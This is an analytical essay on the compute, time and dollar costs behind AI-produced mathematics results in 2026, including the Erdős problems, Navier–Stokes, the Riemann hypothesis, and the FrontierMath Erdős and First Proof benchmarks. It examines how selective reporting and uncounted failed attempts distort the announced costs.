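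In the spring of 2026, Liam Price, a 23-year-old without advanced training in mathematics, gave an open Erdős problem to GPT-5.4 Pro in a single prompt, and the model answered with a proof. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro reportedly solves a longstanding open Erdős math problem*, the model took about 80 minutes to find the solution and another 30 to write it up as a paper. Simons Foundation's *AI Will Be Top of Mind at ICM, Math's Biggest Conference* compared "just over 80 minutes" with the 60 years the problem had gone unsolved.

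The 80 minutes are the elapsed time of one response. If Rybin's guess about parallel copies also holds for GPT-5.4 Pro, the response took between about 7 and 133 agent-hours. Price used a ChatGPT Pro subscription that an AI researcher had given him, so there was no separate bill for this answer.

Price also tried other Erdős problems. "I was just doing Erdős problems as I do sometimes," he told Scientific American for *An amateur just solved a 60-year-old math problem*. He and Kevin Barreto, a mathematics undergraduate at Cambridge, had earlier given ChatGPT problems chosen at random from the website that lists them. Nobody has published how many they tried or how long those attempts took.

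Rybin's note gives a rough idea of what such a habit might involve. It puts the chance that GPT-5.5 Pro, a newer model, solves a minor open problem in one attempt at about 0.4%, or one in 250. At 80 minutes each, 250 attempts would take about 333 hours. This figure does not measure what Price did, because Rybin's rate is an estimate and Problem 1196 was better known than most.

People then had to work out what the model had found. Jared Duker Lichtman, a Stanford mathematician who had got stuck on the problem, told Scientific American that the raw proof was "actually quite poor" and that an expert had to sift through it. Lichtman and Tao shortened it. By May 4, they had joined Price, Barreto and four others on a paper, *Primitive sets and von Mangoldt chains* (Alexeev, Barreto and colleagues, 2026), to digest and document the proof and later developments. Some of that labor went into new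 mathematics, so one can't simply add it to the 80 minutes. But other mathematicians could not yet readily use the model's output on its own.

Tao's explanation of why the search was short is more informative than the search time itself. Everyone who had worked on the problem began with the same standard sequence of moves, and in Tao's view they had "made a slight wrong turn at move one". The model instead began with a formula that was well known in related areas but that nobody had applied to this type of question. Tao concluded that the problem may have been easier than expected.

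The model found a first step that specialists had overlooked, which is a real achievement and arguably more interesting than a long calculation. For the same reason, the 80 minutes are weak evidence of how long the model would need on a problem where the usual first step is right and the difficulty comes later.

### Eight hours by instruction

In July 2026, OpenAI announced that GPT-5.6 Sol had proved the cycle double cover conjecture, which dates from the 1970s. The conjecture concerns networks of points joined by lines, in which no part is connected to the rest by only one line. It states that every such network has a set of loops such that each line belongs to exactly two of them. Sol's proof shows that eight loops are always enough.

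OpenAI released the prompt. According to Scientific American's *ChatGPT just proved another 50-year-old math conjecture*, OpenAI instructed the model to divide the work among up to 64 parallel agents, not to dismiss the problem as unsolved, and to spend "at least 8 hours" before even considering giving up.

A person chose both numbers in advance. Sixty-four is the most agents the model could use, and eight hours is the least time it was supposed to spend before giving up, so the proof could have taken more or less than the 512 agent-hours you get by multiplying them. Scientific American gives no start or finish time for the run.

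A measured duration would not show how hard the conjecture was for Sol either. One agent might have found the main idea in the first 20 minutes, while the others spent the rest of the eight hours checking it or following dead ends. Judging the difficulty would require knowing when the first correct argument appeared, or how often the model succeeds when the prompt allows one, two or four hours.

The prompt still shows that whoever wrote it expected the model to give up too soon. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, told Scientific American that most of the prompt was aimed at getting the model to "put in the effort needed". Many mathematicians have noticed that models cite other people's failed attempts and decline to try. A cheap failure may therefore mean only that the model stopped early, and a success may depend on an instruction that adds almost nothing to the cost. Comparing the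 costs of two models is risky unless both received the same encouragement.

Sutherland also guessed at why such methods were solving old problems. Experts and students may spend less time on a problem once it has a reputation for being hard, so it stays unsolved and its reputation grows. The proof of the cycle double cover conjecture was short and mostly combined methods that people had already tried. But Noga Alon of Princeton pointed out that the conjecture had received "a considerable amount of attention over the years", so neglect can't be the whole explanation in this case.

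### A by-product of the Riemann hypothesis

Anthropic gave a fuller account of a run it announced on August 10, 2026. The zeros of the Riemann zeta function, the places where it equals zero, encode how the prime numbers are distributed. According to the Riemann hypothesis, still open at the time, all the zeros that matter for the primes lie on a single line. Mathematicians had proved this for at least 41.6% of them. Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) describes how an unreleased version of Claude raised this minimum to 67.2%.

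Jarred Sumner, an Anthropic employee who is not a mathematician, had told Claude to "take a real stab" at the hypothesis itself, not to look for this result. In the first session, Claude generated and tried 650 ideas, and none of them worked. Sumner prompted it to try again, and Claude spent a day and a half coordinating about 60 subagents, which ran 2,400 commands and wrote hundreds of short programs. Sumner mostly contributed encouragement such as "keep going". The two sessions together used 31 million output tokens.

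Anthropic gave no price. At the $50 per million tokens that Rybin used, the output would cost $1,550. The subagents also had to read papers, programs and one another's work, which the count excludes. If they read 25 to 128 tokens for every token they wrote, as in Epoch AI's model of agent work, they read between 0.8 and 4 billion tokens. Even at a discounted $0.40 per million for cached input, that would add roughly $300 to $1,600.

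This count is more complete than OpenAI's for its ten results because it includes the first session and its 650 failed ideas. Anthropic also published what the subagents did in the second session. Two developed the key mathematical ideas, and 13 contributed ideas to those two. Another 30 tried to develop new ideas and failed. Another 13 checked the arguments, and the last two helped write the paper.

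A less complete count would have given a much lower cost. Assuming for simplicity that the 60 subagents wrote all 31 million tokens in equal shares, the two that developed the key ideas wrote about 1 million, worth about $50. Anthropic could defensibly have announced that two copies of Claude improved a famous bound for $50. That figure would have excluded the 30 subagents that found nothing, which wrote half of the tokens.

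The count leaves out some of the work and may leave out more. Claude had subagents search for counterexamples, check 54 papers for earlier versions of the result and prove it again from scratch. Anthropic did not say how much of this took place within the two sessions. Two Anthropic mathematicians studied the proof, another employee worked with Claude on a Lean version, and two outside experts examined the paper on short notice. Three days after the announcement, Anthropic updated its post with a revised paper from Claude that had a clearer proof and more historical context. The updated post also credited Aryan, a mathematician the first version had not named, for earlier work that the result draws on.

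The harder problem is deciding which result to match with the 31 million tokens. The run failed to prove the Riemann hypothesis but improved the bound, which nobody had set as a goal. Treating 31 million tokens as the amount needed to improve such a bound assumes that Claude would use about as many if someone asked for the improvement directly. It might need far fewer, since it could skip the 650 ideas aimed at the full hypothesis, or it might never find the right approach, if that approach came out of work on the larger problem.

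A run is also more likely to count as a success if the goal is chosen afterward. A run on the Riemann hypothesis touches many related questions, and Anthropic could have announced progress on any of them. Such a run is more likely to produce something worth a paper than to improve this particular bound, and one run isn't enough to estimate either chance.

None of this counts against the bound itself. Mathematicians often find one thing while looking for another, and noticing that a failed attempt contains a smaller theorem is part of research skill. The run is evidence that Claude could do this, with some persuasion, in an area that specialists had worked on for decades. Sumner's decision to continue after the first session mattered as much to the outcome as any number in the report. If he had stopped there, Anthropic would have had 650 failed ideas and probably nothing to announce.

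## Very large runs, and results announced without a cost

OpenAI's run on the Navier–Stokes problem cost millions of dollars, while the successful runs described so far probably cost a few thousand at most. The problem asks whether the equations of fluid motion allow a smoothly moving fluid to develop a singularity, where its speed grows without limit in a finite time. In 2000, the Clay Mathematics Institute named it one of seven Millennium Prize Problems and offered $1 million for an answer. In September 2026, OpenAI's agents proved that a singularity can form in a fluid that starts at rest and is driven only by a smooth outside force.

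### 130 billion tokens for one proof

OpenAI published an unusually full set of figures for this run. Besides the 88 hours and the roughly 10,000 simultaneous agents, it reported 2.7 million messages and about 130 billion output tokens for the Navier–Stokes problem. The agents wrote about 300 billion tokens across all the problems in the same effort. The table shows these figures in other units, with the assumption behind each conversion.

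| Quantity | Calculation | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| At most 880,000 agent-hours | 10,000 agents × 88 hours | All 10,000 worked from the first hour to the last |
| About 100 years of one agent running without pause | 880,000 ÷ 8,766 hours in a year | The same |
| 13 million output tokens per agent | 130 billion ÷ 10,000 | No other group wrote any of the 130 billion |
| $6.5 million for the proof | 130 billion tokens × $50 per million | The model's output has the same list price as GPT-6 Astra's |
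| $15 million for the whole effort | 300 billion tokens × $50 per million | The same |

The agent-hours figure is the least certain. "On the order of 10,000" agents could mean 5,000 or 20,000, which would halve or double the figure. The group also probably didn't have 10,000 agents from the start, because OpenAI moved agents to this problem partway through, after another group had finished about 50 hours of work. If the large group ran at full size only for the last 38 hours, the maximum falls to 380,000 agent-hours, or 43 agent-years.

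To write 13 million tokens in 88 hours, an agent would have to produce about 41 a second without ever stopping to wait for a tool, and to write them in 38 hours it would have to produce about 95 a second. That is fast for a large model, so other groups on the same problem probably wrote a good part of the 130 billion tokens. The total also averages about 48,000 tokens per message, which suggests that agents spent most of their output on reasoning and little on talking to one another.

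The price is more certain than the agent-hours because several estimates of it are fairly close. OpenAI executives told reporters that solving the problem had cost "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy*. In Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*, Sébastien Bubeck, a mathematician at the company, put the computational cost at several million dollars. Binder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, estimated 6.5 × 10²³ operations and $2.7 million, or about $21 per million output tokens.

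The $6.5 million estimate could be too low or too high. OpenAI described the model as significantly more capable than Astra, so it might have a higher list price. The estimate also leaves out the tokens the agents read, which would add $1.3 million to $6.7 million at 25 to 128 input tokens per output token and $0.40 per million cached input tokens. But the executives may have meant what the computation cost OpenAI, which could be far below list price. None of this would bring the run's price close to those in the previous section.

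Willison also calculated a cost of $15 million for the whole effort, including failures. OpenAI set its agents on all the open Millennium problems and a few others, and the announcement reports two solutions, one to Navier–Stokes and one to a related problem about the Euler equations, which describe fluids without viscosity. The cost per reported solution was therefore $7.5 million. Counting the failures raises the price of the main result to only 2.3 times the cost of the Navier–Stokes work, whereas the same correction multiplied the cost by 54 in the invented trial with 100 problems. The increase was smaller here partly because OpenAI's staff watched the runs and moved agents to the problem that looked most likely to be solved.

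In *OpenAI says it solved Navier-Stokes Millennium Problem in 88 hours*, Metz quotes OpenAI's Noam Brown calling the run a "very expensive process". Brown added that the cost of running AI tends to fall as companies become more efficient.

### What went into the 88 hours

The effort began after OpenAI staff heard a rumor on September 1 that someone had resolved two Millennium problems. The rumor was wrong. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University had used AI models to solve a version of the Euler problem, which carries no prize. But the rumor was still useful to OpenAI because it suggested that current models could solve problems of this kind. A laboratory might spend millions of dollars on an attempt if it believes the chance of success is one in three, but not if it believes the chance is one in ten thousand. Willison compared the episode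 to computer security, where a rumor of a bug can now be enough for someone to find it with AI agents.

OpenAI had been training the model only since August 28, and staff switched the agents to a further trained version when it became available during the run. The 88 hours therefore do not measure any one model. The final version might have needed less time if it had worked from the beginning, and the first version might never have found the proof.

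The Euler result came next, after nearly 100 agents had worked on the problem for about 50 hours, or at most 5,000 agent-hours. If they wrote as many tokens per hour as the table's figures imply for the Navier–Stokes agents, their output was about 740 million tokens, which would cost $37,000 at Astra's price. OpenAI had listed the problem among its "easier" ones, and its staff were surprised when the agents solved it. They decided Navier–Stokes was now the most promising target, took agents off the other Millennium problems, and put the Euler solution into the agents' prompts.

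It is unclear how much the mathematics of the Euler solution contributed to the Navier–Stokes proof. Bubeck said the agents had solved Euler by totally different means from Buckmaster and Alpöge, according to Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy*, while the Navier–Stokes proof used a method similar to theirs. So the Euler result may have been more useful for deciding where to send 10,000 agents than for guiding their work. Either way, the Euler solution used under 1% of the total tokens, and the decision it led to used none.

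Staff also carried ideas between groups. They used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to collect the most useful insights from each group, then wrote follow-up prompts based on those insights. The group that found the proof had received this kind of guidance. "Our role was like a bumble bee", OpenAI researcher Dan Roberts told Metz. OpenAI did not report how many people did this work or for how long.

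GPT-6 Astra then spent 17 hours on formalization, bringing the time from the first agent to a checked proof to about 105 hours. OpenAI gave no separate token count for formalization.

Years of human mathematics also went into the proof. Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had developed a way to build singularities by hand while most specialists relied on computer simulations. Their method stacks infinitely many layers, each a well-behaved solution of the equations, so that the combination blows up. Martínez-Zoroa introduced the techniques in a 2021 dissertation, and by 2023 the pair had a singularity for a version of the Euler equations. That result used an outside force too rough to meet the conditions of the Millennium problem, and the remaining step was to make the force smooth. Quanta Magazine reports that both AI-assisted teams relied heavily on this work. OpenAI's agents could read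 a stored copy of the internet.

The $6.5 million paid for the last stage of an approach that two people had already taken most of the way. OpenAI left out the cost of that earlier work, as mathematicians normally do when they use other people's theorems. But the omission matters for predicting the price of the next famous problem. A problem without such an approach could cost far more, or the agents might not solve it at all.

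The dispute over credit raises the possibility that Buckmaster and Alpöge's work was another input to the result. They had put their drafts into Codex for most of a year. OpenAI said that neither its researchers nor its agents saw that work before its release, and that it accessed no specific user data to solve the problem. It could not rule out that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products had helped improve its models, though it considered this unlikely. If that happened, some of their labor contributed to the result through training, and a token count would not show it.

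### Sixty hours and $100,000 for an attack on HAWK

Six weeks earlier, Anthropic had reported that its model Claude Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, found an attack that effectively halves the key strength of HAWK, a candidate standard for digital signatures. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) gives both the time, 60 hours, and the usage cost, about $100,000.

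Spending $100,000 in 60 hours implies that many copies of the model worked in parallel. One copy writing 50 tokens a second for 60 hours produces 10.8 million tokens, which cost $540 at $50 per million. At that rate, it would take about 185 copies to spend $100,000. A higher price per token or a lot of reading would reduce that number, but would be very unlikely to bring it down to one. "One researcher and 60 hours" describes the human labor and the elapsed time, while the $100,000 is a better guide to how much work the model did.

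A usage bill does not include the researcher's time. Sixty hours at an assumed $200 an hour would add only $12,000, but the researcher's judgment may have been worth more than that. One of the prompts Willison quotes begins "again we are not looking for low hanging fruit", so someone had already given this instruction, presumably after rejecting easier findings. Willison also gives the $100,000 figure for Anthropic's cryptographic work in general. The attack on HAWK cost less than that if the figure covers other searches, and the whole effort cost more if Anthropic left out searches of other ciphers that found nothing.

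### 372 results from about 4,000 problems

On October 6, OpenAI released 722 papers by the internal model behind the Navier–Stokes proof. The company sorted them into 372 groups and said it had given the model about 4,000 problems, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026). Nearly all the earlier announcements left out the number of problems attempted. Dividing the 372 groups by the roughly 4,000 problems gives a success rate of about 9%.

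OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* states that the average result used as much compute as "roughly three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking". Pro is the version of the company's models that uses the most compute per answer. Dent (2026) reports in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* that most of the results came from a single prompt to a single agent.

OpenAI uses hours of Pro thinking to measure compute, though the unit looks like elapsed time. Outsiders can't convert it to agent-hours without knowing how many copies of a model Pro runs at once. If Rybin's guess of 5 to 100 copies is right, three hours of Pro thinking are 15 to 300 agent-hours. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) estimates very roughly that the average result took 1 to 20 million tokens and cost $100 to $1,000. Even at $1,000 each, all 372 results would have cost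 $372,000, a small fraction of the cost of Navier–Stokes.

The three-hour average covers only the problems that produced results, and more than 3,600 produced none. OpenAI did not report the compute spent on those. If each of them also took three hours, the whole effort used 12,000 hours of Pro thinking, or 32 hours per result. But failures tend to run longer than successes, and if each failure took ten hours, the effort used about 100 hours per result.

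The cost per result also depends on what counts as a result. Leech and colleagues report that OpenAI considers 63% of the 372 problems fully solved and another 27% solved in special cases, and that 42% came with a complete Lean proof. The last column of the table uses an assumed cost of $100 to $1,000 for each of the 4,000 attempts, whether or not it succeeded.

| What counts as a result | Number | Share of 4,000 problems | Whole effort per result |
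|---|---|---|---|
| Any group of papers | 372 | 9.3% | $1,100 to $10,800 |
| A full solution or a special case | About 335 | 8.4% | $1,200 to $11,900 |
| A full solution | About 234 | 5.9% | $1,700 to $17,100 |
| A complete Lean proof | About 156 | 3.9% | $2,600 to $25,600 |

The strictest row is too harsh a measure of what the model solved, because a proof can be correct before anyone formalizes it, and OpenAI planned to add more Lean proofs. The first row is too generous because it counts partial results as equal to full ones. The model's results are remarkable on any of these counts. Several thousand dollars for a full solution to an open problem would be cheap if the problem mattered, and Leech and colleagues list 90 of the 372 among the 500 open problems in mathematics that AI systems had ranked as most important.

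The total was still changing in the days after the release. By October 10, OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for mathematics at this level. Torres (2026) reports in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* that in November Quanta Magazine referred to 377 results.

Some of the results also depend on others. One paper, on Hilbert's tenth problem for fractions, asks whether an algorithm can tell if any given equation has a solution in fractions. Its proof uses two other new theorems from the same release. A mistake in either theorem would also invalidate this proof, and the cost of the main result should include the runs that produced both theorems.

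Formalizing the solutions may have cost more than finding them. Binder estimated that solving a problem cost an average of $110 in computation, based on nine problems with usable data, and that formalizing a solution cost an average of $940, based on 49. The averages come from different sets of problems, so their ratio is only rough. If OpenAI's three hours cover the search for a proof but not the Lean version, the computer-checked results cost several times as much as readers would infer from the announcement.

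The release gives no separate compute figure for its most striking result. OpenAI's model proved that no zero of the zeta function has a real part above 7/8 (the Riemann hypothesis puts the important ones at 1/2). Earlier mathematicians had excluded only a region that narrows as the imaginary part grows. OpenAI said the proof did not come from its standard procedure, and Leech and colleagues take that to mean it used far more than three hours of compute. If the three-hour average includes this run, the run used at most about 1,100 hours of Pro thinking, the total for all 372 results. If the average excludes it, the average gives no upper limit for the run.

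### The Riemann hypothesis

On November 20, Alpöge announced a proof of the full Riemann hypothesis, found with Claude. The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean, with no human-readable paper. The communities that maintain Lean and its mathematical library certified it the next day. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) describes a separate check. Rubinstein, a number theorist at the University of Waterloo, compiled all 175,187 files, confirmed that the theorems rest only on Lean's three standard axioms, and ran the proof through a second, independently written checking program. Rubinstein found no errors.

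None of these checks required knowing what it cost to find the proof, and their results would have been the same whether Claude had used a laptop for an afternoon or a data center for a month.

Nobody outside Anthropic seems to know which of these is closer to the truth. Grey Enlightenment complained in *You couldn’t have proved the Riemann hypothesis on a $200/month Claude/GPT plan* (2026), a blog post from the day of the announcement, that Alpöge had not disclosed how much of the company's computing power the proof used. No figure appears to have followed by early December. Binder wrote on December 2, about AI mathematics in general, that the laboratories "do not release the relevant information".

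Grey Enlightenment guessed that the proof took at least 1,000 times as much computation as its writer's recent mathematical project, which had cost $1,300 in subscriptions and extra usage. If cost scaled with computation, the proof would have cost at least $1.3 million. But subscription fees are a poor measure of computation, and no calculation supports the factor of 1,000.

The length of a finished proof is no guide to the cost of finding it. At an assumed ten tokens per line, writing this proof's 17 million lines once takes 170 million tokens, or $8,500 at $50 per million. That is not a safe minimum, since Claude could have written programs that generated some of the lines. Five days after the announcement, a version with only 76,000 lines appeared, and Rubinstein's computer checks confirmed that one too. By the same method, writing it would cost $38.

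Elapsed time is almost as hard to determine. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Alpöge's letter includes a timeline from October 6 to November 16, about six weeks. The first entry is a result that OpenAI published that day. Anyone estimating the cost of the Riemann proof would have to decide whether to include the run by a competitor's model that helped to start it.

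The 31 million tokens from Anthropic's failed attempt in August count toward the compute for the whole effort, as do the tokens from any other failed attempts at the hypothesis that Anthropic has not mentioned. The August tokens probably should not be counted in the compute for the successful work, because the company did not expect the techniques from that run to lead to a proof.

Alpöge's knowledge was another input. Alpöge had planned since student days to work on the hypothesis and had tried to learn every tool that might help. In the letter, Alpöge describes choosing two ideas to combine and steering Claude to the right setting before the model pulled ahead. A Quanta Magazine article that Torres summarizes contrasts these months of expert guidance with OpenAI's October results, most of which came from one prompt.

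We therefore can't yet say that a proof like this is cheap, or that anyone with a subscription could produce one. Grey Enlightenment makes the opposite claim, that a $200 monthly plan could not have been enough. This is more plausible, since Alpöge used internal models and had access to an AI company's computers, but checking it would also require a token count, which Anthropic has not given.

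## Tests with a fixed budget and every attempt counted

Outsiders can't estimate what Anthropic spent on the Riemann hypothesis, but they can run other models and publish the full cost. Several groups did this in 2026. They fixed a list of problems, had one or more systems try every problem, and reported the failures along with the successes, which gives real success rates. The costs need more careful reading, because "dollars per problem" can mean the cost per problem attempted or per problem solved.

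### Sixty-eight conjectures at $300 each

Thomas Bloom, a mathematician at the University of Manchester who runs the website that catalogs Erdős's problems, chose the 68 conjectures in *FrontierMath Erdős* because they seemed the hardest and most interesting. The site listed 652 open problems in August 2026. A solution to any of the 68 had to be good enough for a high-level journal if a person had written it.

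Bloom and Tom Adamczewski of Epoch AI then gave five models one attempt at each conjecture, with at most $300 and 72 hours per attempt. The models had no internet access, but they had Lean, other mathematical software, an offline collection of 476,000 mathematics papers, and a tool that showed their remaining money and time. To succeed, a model had to write a complete Lean proof of the conjecture or of its negation. A separate program checked the proof and confirmed that the model had not altered the statement.

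A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68. It disproved conjecture #74 for $218 in 15 hours and proved #126 for $247 in 16 hours. The other four models, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and 5.1, solved none.

Conjecture #74 is about coloring the points of a network so that linked points always differ. Erdős and two colleagues suspected that a network could need infinitely many colors even if every finite part could be colored with two after removing a few links. Astra proved that three colors are enough when the number of links to remove grows slowly enough with the size of the part. Conjecture #126 is about how many primes divide at least one of the sums formed by adding every pair of n whole numbers. Erdős and Paul Turán had shown that this count grows at least as fast as log n, and Astra's best proof raises that lower bound to the square root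 of n.

The two successful runs cost $233 on average. The other 66 attempts, at $300 each, come to $19,800. The whole effort therefore cost $20,265, or about $10,100 per solved conjecture, which is 44 times the average cost of a successful run.

Two successes are too few to measure the success rate precisely. For other conjectures of this kind, the 95% range for that rate is about 0.4% to 10%, so the cost per solved problem could be roughly $3,000 to $80,000.

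### A budget metered at the wrong price

The real bill was higher than $20,265 because Epoch AI's software priced Astra's tokens at the rates for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had not yet published Astra's prices, which turned out to be about twice as high. Attempts that stopped at a nominal $300 had used tokens worth $545 to $572 at Astra's own prices.

Adamczewski and Bloom corrected this afterward by recalculating the cost of every attempt from its token counts and accepting only solutions that had cost $300 or less at the actual prices. They could leave the failed attempts as failures, since an attempt that failed with more money would presumably have failed with less. The correction changed one outcome. Astra had also disproved conjecture #1 in this run, but they did not count it because it had cost $405.

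They could not correct the spending figures the model had seen while it was working. When Astra had spent $300, its budget tool showed about $160 spent and $140 left. If it had seen the true figure, it might have rushed to finish the disproof of #1, or dropped it for lack of money.

The paper states that all its costs for Astra are at actual prices, but that can't be true of the total for the benchmark run, because the 65 attempts that found nothing would alone have cost at least $35,000.

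| Figure | At which prices |
|---|---|
| $300 cap during the run | Nominal (Sol's prices) |
| $218 and $247 for the two solutions | Actual (Astra's prices) |
| Roughly $20,000 for the benchmark run | Nominal, or actual with the cap enforced; the tokens Astra used cost about $37,000 |
| Roughly $10,000 expected per solved conjecture | Actual, with the cap enforced |
| Over $220,000 for all attempts, including later ones | Actual, according to the paper |

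If the last total were nominal too, the actual one would be about $400,000 or more. "Actual" here still means list price.

The mistake was useful because it in effect tested Astra with two different caps. With $300 per conjecture, Astra solved two, at about $10,100 each. With about $550, it solved three, at about $12,400 each or $37,000 in total. The third solution therefore added about $17,000 to the total cost, although the run that found it cost $405.

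### More attempts at the same conjectures

Epoch AI later retried the same conjectures with the same version of Astra. Epoch AI warns in *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) that these attempts were unsystematic and do not count toward the benchmark score. Budgets were larger, the agent's setup varied, and some conjectures got more attempts than others. The table includes the attempts from the benchmark run.

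| Conjecture | Subject | Solved in | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|---|
| #1 | Sets of numbers whose subsets all have different sums | 2 of 4 attempts | $405, $1,384 |
| #74 | Coloring networks | 6 of 6 | $47, $84, $150, $183, $218, $271 |
| #126 | Primes that divide sums of pairs | 4 of 4 | $154, $194, $247, $249 |
| #548 | Trees inside networks with many links | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| #571 | How many links a network can have without containing a given pattern | 1 of 3 | $617 |

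The cheapest successful attempts, one per conjecture, cost $1,586 in total. A company could truthfully have announced that its model had solved five important Erdős problems for under $1,600. One of them, #1, dates from 1931, and Erdős called it "perhaps my first serious problem".

All the attempts together cost over $220,000, about 139 times as much, or $44,000 per solved conjecture. The 14 successful runs, including repeats, cost about $4,600 in total. Most of the rest was spent on conjectures that Astra never solved, including 56 on which it completed a total of 172 attempts.

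If the $220,000 includes the benchmark run, the later attempts cost about $183,000 and added only two conjectures, #548 and #571, to the three that Astra had already solved at the larger accidental budget. That is over $90,000 for each new one. This average should not be used as a price for the next conjecture, because Epoch AI decided what to retry, how often and with how much money as it went along.

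The repeats are more useful for showing how much luck affects a single announced cost. Astra disproved #74 every time, but the most expensive disproof cost nearly six times as much as the cheapest, and the working time ranged from 5 to 19 hours. The benchmark run was the second most expensive of the six. For #1, one success cost over three times as much as the other and two attempts failed, which the $405 run alone would not show.

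From a first look, Bloom thought that the six disproofs of #74 contained three distinct arguments and that the four proofs of #126 also contained three. The two disproofs of #1 were essentially the same. One argument for #126 gave growth like the eighth root of n, another the cube root, and the strongest the square root, so a cheaper run may have produced a weaker theorem.

These repeats also suggest that the 3% score is more stable than two successes out of 68 would imply. All ten solutions of #74 and #126 cost less than $300, and no other conjecture was solved for less than that. Another run on this list with the same model and cap would therefore probably have solved the same two. The outcome could be quite different on another list, and the wide range of 0.4% to 10% reflects that uncertainty.

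They also strengthen the comparison between models. A difference of two out of 68 against none out of 68 could easily be chance. But Astra solved #74 and #126 in all ten attempts, while the other four models failed on both, for a total of eight failures. Excluding the two successes that drew attention to these conjectures, Astra still succeeded in eight out of eight attempts. Chance is a poor explanation for that difference, at least on these two conjectures.

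We know much less about the success rates for #548 and #571. Each had one success in three attempts, which is compatible with a success rate anywhere from about 1% to 91%. Their results were the same even though the proof of #548, a conjecture from 1962, is short and elegant, while Bloom considers the proof of #571 the most difficult of the five.

### Ten unpublished problems and thirty referees

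Nobody knew in advance whether an AI system could solve any of Bloom's 68 conjectures, or whether they all have reasonably short proofs. The First Proof project removes the second doubt by using problems that mathematicians have solved in their own research but not published. Each problem therefore has a known proof that no model can have read.

In the first batch, in February 2026, anyone could try the problems, and the organizers did not grade the answers. OpenAI's *First Proof submissions* reports that, for some problems, the company presented "the best of a few attempts, selected by human judgment". Those answers don't show how often a single attempt succeeds.

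For the second batch, in late May and early June, the organizers ran the systems themselves. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes ten problems from ten fields, each with a proof of at most eight pages. Each of four systems received all ten problems at once and had 24 hours to answer without human help. The organizers set no limit on tokens, so they did not cap spending.

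Thirty experts refereed the answers without knowing which system had written them, and the editors gave each answer a single verdict. An answer passed if it was essentially flawless or needed only minor revisions, meaning fixes so easy that nobody would have to check them. Seven of the ten problems received at least one passing answer.

The dollar figures cover every problem attempted, whether or not the answer passed, so readers can calculate both the average cost of a passing answer and the total cost of all attempts divided by the number of passes. The figures range from $8 to $951 per problem, which Tao (2026) summarized in *Mathematics in the Age of AI* as tens to hundreds of dollars.

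| System | Problems passed | Total cost | Average passing answer | Total cost per pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil (ETH Zurich and Aarhus) | 6 | $3,186 | $207 | $531 |
| Moonshot (UCLA) | 5 | $4,799 | $393 | $960 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro, one prompt per problem | 5 | $117 | $11 | $23 |
| Momus (Princeton) | 1 | $1,014 | $115 | $1,014 |

The first three systems passed at least half the problems, so there were few failures to pay for. Counting those failures makes the cost only two or three times as high, compared with 44 times for Astra on Bloom's conjectures.

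ProofCouncil and Moonshot are scaffolds built mainly on GPT-5.5 Pro, so the table also shows what the scaffolding gained for its extra cost. ProofCouncil gave no answer to one problem because of errors in OpenAI's service, and *ProofCouncil* (2026) compares it with a single prompt to GPT-5.5 Pro on the other nine. ProofCouncil passed six and the single prompt passed four. ProofCouncil cost about $3,100 more on those nine, or roughly $1,500 for each additional pass, though its developers had not tried to make it cheap.

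One of the two additional problems was about randomly driven heat equations. ProofCouncil solved it for $313 with an argument that differed from the human one, and all three referees rated the proof essentially flawless. Moonshot, which used the same underlying model, spent $642 on the problem, the most of any system, and its answer failed.

Token counts would have been an even worse guide to ability. Momus wrote 78 million output tokens and passed one problem, while GPT-5.5 Pro wrote fewer than half a million and passed five. Momus used a different model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, and Momus's developers reported that timeouts had corrupted part of the run. The organizers also had to estimate the cost of Momus's run from list prices.

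A pass could also be cheap because much of the work already existed. Problem 2 was a variant of a conjecture about paper Möbius bands that the contributor, Richard Schwartz, had recently proved. GPT-5.5 Pro passed it for $12. All three passing systems adapted Schwartz's published proof to the new setting, and none properly credited it. Schwartz had written beforehand that a good graduate student who knew that proof could solve the problem fairly quickly, while someone who didn't might need years.

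The bill does not include the time of the referees, who wrote at least two reports on each of 39 answers. If each of the 30 referees spent two eight-hour days on this, at $200 an hour, the grading would have cost $96,000, more than ten times the compute cost of all four systems combined.

Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery*, report that Ansatz, a later system from a UCLA team that overlaps with Moonshot's, passed all ten problems in this batch. A model judged nine of the ten complete, and the team counted a partial result on the tenth as a pass. The total also includes searches that the team continued. The team says these outcomes differ from expert validation, so they can't be compared with the referees' five or six.

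First Proof released a third batch on October 14, again with ten unpublished problems and 24 hours per system. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) reports that ProofCouncil passed nine, GPT-6 Astra seven, and three other systems four, three and none. ProofCouncil's rise from six to nine doesn't measure improvement, because the problems were new and wrong answers could now receive negative marks.

### A few hundred dollars per solved problem

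Google DeepMind's figures measure something different from First Proof's, though they look similar. In *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search*, Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues (2026) ran an agent on all 353 Lean statements of open Erdős problems in a public collection. It proved nine of them, at a cost of "a few hundred dollars per problem". It also proved 44 of 492 conjectures from the Online Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences (OEIS).

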